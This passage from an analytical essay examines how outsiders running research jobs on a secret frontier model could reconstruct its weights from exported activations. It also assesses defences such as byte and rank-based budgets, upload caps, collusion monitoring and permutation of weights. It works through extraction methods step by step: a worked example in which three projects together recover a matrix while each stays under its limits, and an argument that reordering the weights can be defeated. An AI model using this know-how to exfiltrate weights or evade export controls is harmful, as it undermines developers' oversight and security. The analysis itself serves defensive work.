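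If activations are released, an outsider can fit each layer to its true inputs and outputs, so a mistake in layer 3 doesn't affect the estimate of layer 4. The errors combine only when the copied model runs.

Research on quantization gives some idea of how much damage small errors in a reconstructed model's layers would do. Quantization stores weights with fewer digits to save memory, which introduces similar errors. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) proves a bound in which each later block can amplify an early error. If every block amplified an error by 5%, it would be about 23 times as large after 64 blocks.

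Large trained models do much better than that. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) reports that storing the weights of Qwen3-32B in a four-bit format lowered its average accuracy on six tests by only 0.43 percentage points. The error relative to the size of the activations stopped growing in the later layers, but it kept growing in a copy of the model with random weights. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that most of the error at any layer comes from earlier layers. The smaller Qwen3 models amplify this error in their middle layers, while the larger ones mostly preserve or slightly reduce it.

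*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) finds that a stolen network, unlike a cryptographic system, can work well with some wrong values. A ReLU, for example, removes an error whenever the correct and incorrect values are both negative. A developer therefore shouldn't count on small errors ruining a stolen copy of a large model. Quantized models also work despite small errors throughout, but the comparison is limited because an attack may leave a whole neuron or expert missing.

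An outsider can also try to correct the errors by fitting each layer of the copy to produce the original's true outputs from the copy's own faulty inputs. *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?* (2026) studies this method for quantized models and finds that it is guaranteed to reduce the final error only under some assumptions. Training the assembled copy on the original's outputs might correct more of the errors. Similarly, Zheng and colleagues adjusted all the parameters of a block together at the end of their attack.

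### Training a copy instead

Someone who wants only the model's abilities can avoid these difficulties by training a functional copy, usually called the student, on its outputs. The volume bound gives little protection against this, because the student starts with its own weights and may already have most of the abilities it needs. A billion tokens of text take up about 4 GB, which is 0.2% of the size of the trillion-weight model and would take 40 days to release at 100 MB a day.

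*Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) studies the basic method, in which the student model learns only from the original's answers to many prompts. The student can score well on average similarity even if its answers are easy to tell apart from the original's.

A student model can learn more from richer outputs. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) notes that several of the main training methods need the original model's probabilities for every possible next token. Providers of closed models usually hide these, so copiers have to learn from text alone, but a research job might well export them. In some of the experiments in *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025), the original model had memorised labels that followed no pattern, so a student could not work out the labels of examples it had never seen. Students trained on the original's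 numerical outputs for some of the examples could nevertheless learn labels for others. In a simple linear model, this is possible because every logit gives an equation about the weights. Written reasoning may also help copiers, according to *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026), which tries to make it less useful for training.

Hidden activations could also help by giving the student a target to match at every layer. The only direct evidence comes from the tiny networks that Sarangi and colleagues copied and from the adapters in *VeilTune*, whose base model was public. A student with a different width from the original could not match its activations directly and would first have to learn a mapping between them. The benefit for copying a frontier model is therefore uncertain.

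Copies made through queries alone "typically significantly underperform the teacher model", according to Brown and colleagues. Such a copy can still be better than any model the copier could have trained independently.

### What anyone has actually recovered

There is no documented case of anyone reconstructing a large model from permitted research outputs. The closest result on a commercial model is still the recovery of the last layers of OpenAI's ada and babbage, which used an interface open to customers. The largest complete transformer block researchers have recovered had about a million random weights, a millionth of the trillion in the example.

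In 2024 Carlini and colleagues gave five reasons why earlier attacks on whole networks did not scale to commercial language models. These models accept only tokens, use activation functions other than ReLU, contain parts such as attention and normalisation, are far larger, and return numbers of limited precision. The attack by Zheng and colleagues has since overcome the problems of activation functions, architecture and precision, at least for a single block. Size is still an obstacle. The restriction to tokens is too, unless a research job can write activations into a layer.

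The lack of cases is weak evidence of safety, because hardly any facility yet lets outsiders run such jobs on a secret frontier model. The Gemini pilot released answers to prompts, which reveal much less than activations. Researchers could learn more by trying the regression on every layer of a large open model and comparing the recovered weights with the true ones.

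## Limiting what accumulates from jobs on model weights

A facility that opened a secret frontier model to research jobs could start with the existing controls for confidential records. Some would protect weights better than they protect people, but others, including differential privacy, would protect the wrong thing.

### Which controls carry over

The facility could limit how many numbers all jobs together may return from any one layer. A maximum of this kind would make sense for weights, although a minimum number of records has no useful equivalent.

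Checking outputs by type carries over only partly to jobs on model weights. A checker can treat a table of test scores as safe and a merged matrix as unsafe, but the risk of an adapter depends on the code that made it. An adapter trained for a single step reveals part of a gradient, and *LoREnc* puts the strongest part of the base weights into its adapters, yet both kinds of adapter are pairs of thin matrices. Blocking one type of output may also fail to stop an attack. Oksuz and colleagues describe attackers who, when a service doesn't provide explanations of a model's behaviour, work them out from its predictions and keep part of the advantage.

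Release logs should work better for model weights than for tables. A checker comparing two health projects has to find out how each defined its groups, whereas "the input of layer 16 for this text" means the same thing in every job. Software could compare each new release with all earlier ones if the log recorded the model version, the point in the network, the text, the number format and any values the job wrote into the network.

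Refusals are also less of a problem for model weights than for patient records. A refusal can disclose a patient's diagnosis, but a yes-or-no decision carries at most one bit, and a trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up 16 trillion bits.

Noise is much less promising because it partly cancels over many positions in the regression on activations, as rounding errors do. Suppose a typical weight is 0.016, the inputs vary by about 1 and the outputs are also around 1. To keep the error in the estimated weights as large as the weights themselves after 100,000 positions, the facility would need noise about five times the size of the outputs. The review by Oksuz and colleagues includes an attack on image classifiers in which simple noise in the explanations changed the copy's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points.

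*A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chabanne, Despiegel and Guiga, 2020) proposes inserting small extra networks between a model's layers, each trained to pass on its input almost unchanged, with a little noise. The model's predictions stay mostly the same, but the extra networks add bends to its output that an attacker must tell apart from those of the real neurons. This defends against attacks that look for bends in ReLU networks. It would not help against someone who has a layer's inputs and outputs, because they can estimate the layer's weights by regression, which doesn't use bends.

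### Why differential privacy does not fit

To apply differential privacy to a model, the facility has to decide what counts as a record, and neither of the obvious choices works.

If each weight is a record, the facility can hide any single weight while releasing general patterns across the weights. This suits medical data, but a thief of model weights wants those general patterns. The guarantee also weakens in proportion to the number of weights considered together, so an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 for one weight becomes 10 for a group of 100 and gives no meaningful protection to a layer of 16.8 million.

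If the whole model is a single record, every result must be almost equally likely whichever model is inside. Suppose a safety test returns "pass" or "fail", with $\varepsilon = 1$. If a safe model passes 73% of the time, a dangerous one must pass at least 27% of the time, because the two probabilities can differ by a factor of at most $e$, or about 2.7. The facility could reduce the uncertainty by repeating the test, but each repetition would use up more of the privacy budget. The guarantee would protect the weights by preventing anyone from learning much about the model, so it would also defeat the purpose of the research.

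Differential privacy may still help protect people whose data the developer used to train the model. Oksuz and colleagues conclude that differential privacy, noise, rate limits and access controls protect different things, and that no defence works everywhere.

### What a running account could measure

A facility could keep a budget but count something other than privacy loss. The simplest quantity to count is the number of bytes that have left the facility, since byte counts can be added together.

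The account should cover all users and every version of a model that shares the same base, since several fine-tuned versions can together expose the base. It does not have to last forever, because developers often replace their best models within a year, whereas patients' records stay sensitive for decades. A model trained from scratch could start a new account at zero, but the old account would have to stay open as long as the old weights were worth stealing.

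Bytes are a crude measure, however. A 67 MB file of paired activations can expose a layer, while a 67 MB archive of test answers exposes almost nothing about any particular weight. A second account could therefore count the independent equations that outsiders have for each matrix. For a matrix with $n$ inputs and no biases, let $X$ be the table of inputs at every position where an outsider can calculate both the input and the output. The share of the matrix that the releases determine is then

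$$\frac{\operatorname{rank}(X)}{n}.$$

The rank is the number of independent rows in $X$, so repeating a text adds bytes but no equations. If the layer has biases, the facility adds a column of ones to $X$ and divides the rank by $n + 1$. With this column, the inputs (3, 2), (4, 3) and (5, 4) from the earlier example have a rank of 2 out of 3, which is why they couldn't determine the weights. The facility can calculate the rank exactly because it has all the activations.

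This measure can still make a release look safer than it is. Because a few directions account for most of the variation in some models' activations, an outsider with equations for 10% of the directions might copy most of what the layer does in practice. A facility could check for this by attacking its own releases: fitting each matrix to everything released so far, replacing the original in the real model with the estimate, and measuring how much worse the model became. Like the Census Bureau's test of its own tables, this would cover only attacks that the facility had thought of, but a regression on one layer takes little enough computation to repeat after every release.

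### Three projects and one matrix

The account also has to include values that nobody has released but that outsiders can calculate. In most language models, the attention part of a block ends with a matrix $W$. It takes the combined output of the attention heads, $h$, and adds the result to the residual stream, $r$:

$$r' = r + Wh.$$

Suppose that three projects study the same public text. Project A exports the residual stream before the attention part, project B exports the heads' output, and project C exports the residual stream afterwards. With two numbers per vector, their files might contain these values:

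| Position | Project A: $r$ | Project B: $h$ | Project C: $r'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −2) | (3, 2) | (5, 3) |
| 2 | (6, 1) | (1, 4) | (4, 6) |

No single file or pair of files determines $W$. The files from A and B are consistent with every possible $W$. Those from A and C reveal the product $Wh$ but not $h$. They also contain the input and output of the whole attention part, which would help with a harder attack. Someone with only the files from B and C might ignore $r$ and solve for $W$, but would get the wrong rows, (1.2, 0.7) and (0, 1.5).

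With all three files, an outsider subtracts $r$ from $r'$ to get (4, 5) and (−2, 5). The first row of $W$ must then satisfy

$$3w_1 + 2w_2 = 4, \qquad w_1 + 4w_2 = -2,$$

so it is (2, −1). The second row is (1, 1) by the same method. This is the matrix of the small layer from the beginning.

At a width of 4,096, each project would need to export only 4,096 independent positions, or about 34 MB at 16 bits per number. Each would stay well below a personal limit of 100 MB, but together they would expose 16.8 million weights. They would also comply with a rule against releasing both the input and the output of the same matrix, because nobody exported the output, $Wh$. Software could detect the problem by using the model's architecture to work out which values can be calculated from the released ones.

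One possible defence is to change the weights between jobs. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a proposal from 2024, points out that a developer can reorder a transformer's neurons, attention heads and activation dimensions without changing what the model computes. The purpose is to make it harder for a thief to copy the weights piece by piece. It would also stop an outsider from simply subtracting A's file from C's, because their entries would be in different orders. But if $P$ is the unknown reordering of C's file, then

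$$Pr' = Pr + (PW)h,$$

and an outsider can estimate $P$ and $PW$ together by using both $r$ and $h$ as explanatory variables. This follows from the algebra and is not a tested attack, but it suggests that reordering would only double the number of positions needed, to 8,192.

Giving each project different texts would probably work better, since the three files can be combined only if they cover the same positions. The facility would have to check the texts for overlap, and researchers could no longer compare their activations on a shared benchmark.

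### Caps on outgoing data

The best-documented limit at an AI developer is a cap on how fast data can leave. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary" controls on outgoing bandwidth from the computing environments that hold the weights. Because the weights are so large, a thief would have to send an unusual amount of data, which gives security staff time to notice and block it. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for someone who had already broken into many of its systems. To set them up, the company also had to find out what data was leaving and why.

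Anthropic has not published the limits, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. In February 2026 Anthropic listed the same controls in a risk report, but said that nation-state attackers and insiders who can access systems that process the weights were outside the scope of its protections. Outside researchers whose code runs beside the weights would have something close to that access.

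Redwood Research's proposal goes further and considers capping the total amount of data that leaves. It estimates that a developer's best model may produce about as many tokens in its lifetime as it has weights, give or take a few orders of magnitude. The developer could compress those tokens by training a weaker model, whose theft it could tolerate, to predict them, and sending only the corrections. In the optimistic case, this would take 0.1 bits per token, so a trillion tokens would take 12.5 GB, far less than the 2 TB of a model with a trillion weights. The proposal gives a 25% chance that such a cap could cheaply force thieves to enter the building, and a 60% chance that compression and upload limits would be a useful line of defence even without strong guarantees. It describes these figures as one person's guesses after some 30 to 50 hours of thought.

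Brown and colleagues also recommend limiting transfers between servers inside the data centre, so that an attacker who controls the internet-facing servers still can't get the weights quickly. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) adds quotas, fixed output formats, identity checks and a rule that every outgoing message must answer an incoming request. A research facility could easily adopt the last rule, since every result already belongs to a job. Messages hidden in permitted outputs are a separate problem. Checking the model's outputs can limit this problem but not remove it, according to *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026).

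### Monitoring what users have learned together

Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017), in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, made an early attempt to measure cumulative disclosure across several users. They studied decision trees, simple models that sort an input by asking a series of questions about it. One version of their monitor trains its own tree on the queries and answers that a user has accumulated. It then compares how well that tree and the original separate a set of test examples into classes:

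$$\text{extraction status} = 100 \times \frac{\text{information gain of the user's tree}}{\text{information gain of the original tree}}.$$

Information gain measures how much a tree reduces uncertainty about the class of an example. A version that uses fewer resources stores only the range of inputs each user has tried in each part of the original tree, and calculates how much of the input space those ranges cover.

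Users may share their answers, so the monitor also looks for the group that has jointly learned the most. It starts with the user who has learned the most, then repeatedly adds whoever contributes the most new information. Finding a group of five among 1,000 users this way takes about 5,000 tests, while checking every possible group would take about 8 trillion. In an experiment in which ten users attacked the same model with 1,000 queries each, the faster version gave a status of 28% for one user, 51% for three and 69% for five. An alarm set at 50% for each user would have missed an attack that three of them could carry out together.

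Kesarwani and colleagues planned to extend the monitor to neural networks. Training a separate copy of a frontier model on each user's answers would be far too expensive, and a small copy might seriously underestimate what a well-funded attacker could learn. The approach is more practical for activations, because the monitor only has to run a regression. A facility could also skip the search for suspicious groups and assume that everyone shares everything, as the account of equations does. This is safer because published results are available to everyone. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao et al., 2025) likewise describes extraction as the gradual accumulation of knowledge from a model's responses.

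### Current services

NDIF shows what researchers would want from such a facility. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024) explains that users write ordinary code for an experiment, mark the values they want to keep, and send the experiment to a server that already has the model loaded. One short example changes three neurons in Llama-3.1-8B so that the model completes "The truth is the" with "lie", and returns only the model's output. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, users can examine and modify every step of the computation. The service is free for researchers and students with a US affiliation or a collaborator in the US.

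NDIF blocks direct access to the weights, permits only operations on an approved list, and tracks each person's use. These measures keep users from interfering with each other's experiments or taking more than a fair share of the hardware. They would not keep the weights secret, because a job can save the input and output of the same matrix. This is harmless for NDIF's models, which are public. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that companies could adopt the system for secret models, but a company that did so would need to add limits on what users can save.

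Such limits fit more naturally into PySyft, software for remote analysis of private data. OpenMined's *Jobs API (.jobs)* describes how a researcher's code runs as a job on the data owner's server and how the researcher retrieves the results when the job finishes. The owner could update the account before the researcher retrieves them. In the Gemini pilot, both sides approved the code in advance, which was manageable because the code returned answers to prompts. If a job exported activations, the approvers would also need to know what earlier jobs had exported.

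Evaluators can also work inside the developer, where they have less need to export anything. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated in October 2026, commits the company to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access to models and internal information than outside evaluators usually get. Anthropic planned to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support such access, including funding and independence. The roadmap contains no rules about what embedded evaluators may take away.

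### What the limits cost researchers

A cap on exports would hardly affect researchers who need only scores and charts. If 200 projects equally shared an allowance of 100 MB a day, each could export 0.5 MB. That is enough for 100 tables of results or about 60 steering vectors, but for raw activations from one layer it covers only about 60 positions. Exporting a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 directions would use the whole facility's allowance for 11 days.

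Much of this work can be done at or near the data centre. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with Petals, a service that sends activations to the user's computer and back whenever an experiment changes them. NDIF was much faster because it calculated the result on the server and returned only that result. A job subject to limits on output scores could likewise use the full probabilities on the server and return only the loss. Redwood Research suggests giving researchers computers next to the data centre, with a separate upload limit, so that they can work with large files without taking them away.

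Stronger isolation reduces productivity more. In May 2026 Anthropic was sceptical that fully isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments to test how much they would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. The roadmap gives no figures for the reduction.

Adding noise to activations would harm research while doing little to protect the weights. Noise five times the size of each activation would ruin any study of a single sentence, but it would largely cancel in an average over 100,000 positions. Restricting the release of either the inputs or the outputs of each layer would do less harm, because researchers could still look for concepts in the activations at one point. It would mainly affect people who study how a layer transforms its input, who would have to do their whole analysis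 inside the secure environment.

Keeping large results inside the facility also makes research harder to check. The facility could store a sparse autoencoder and let later jobs use it, so the people who trained it could continue their work. But anyone who wanted to verify their findings would have to apply for access to the same facility, and the model's developer might decide who gets it.
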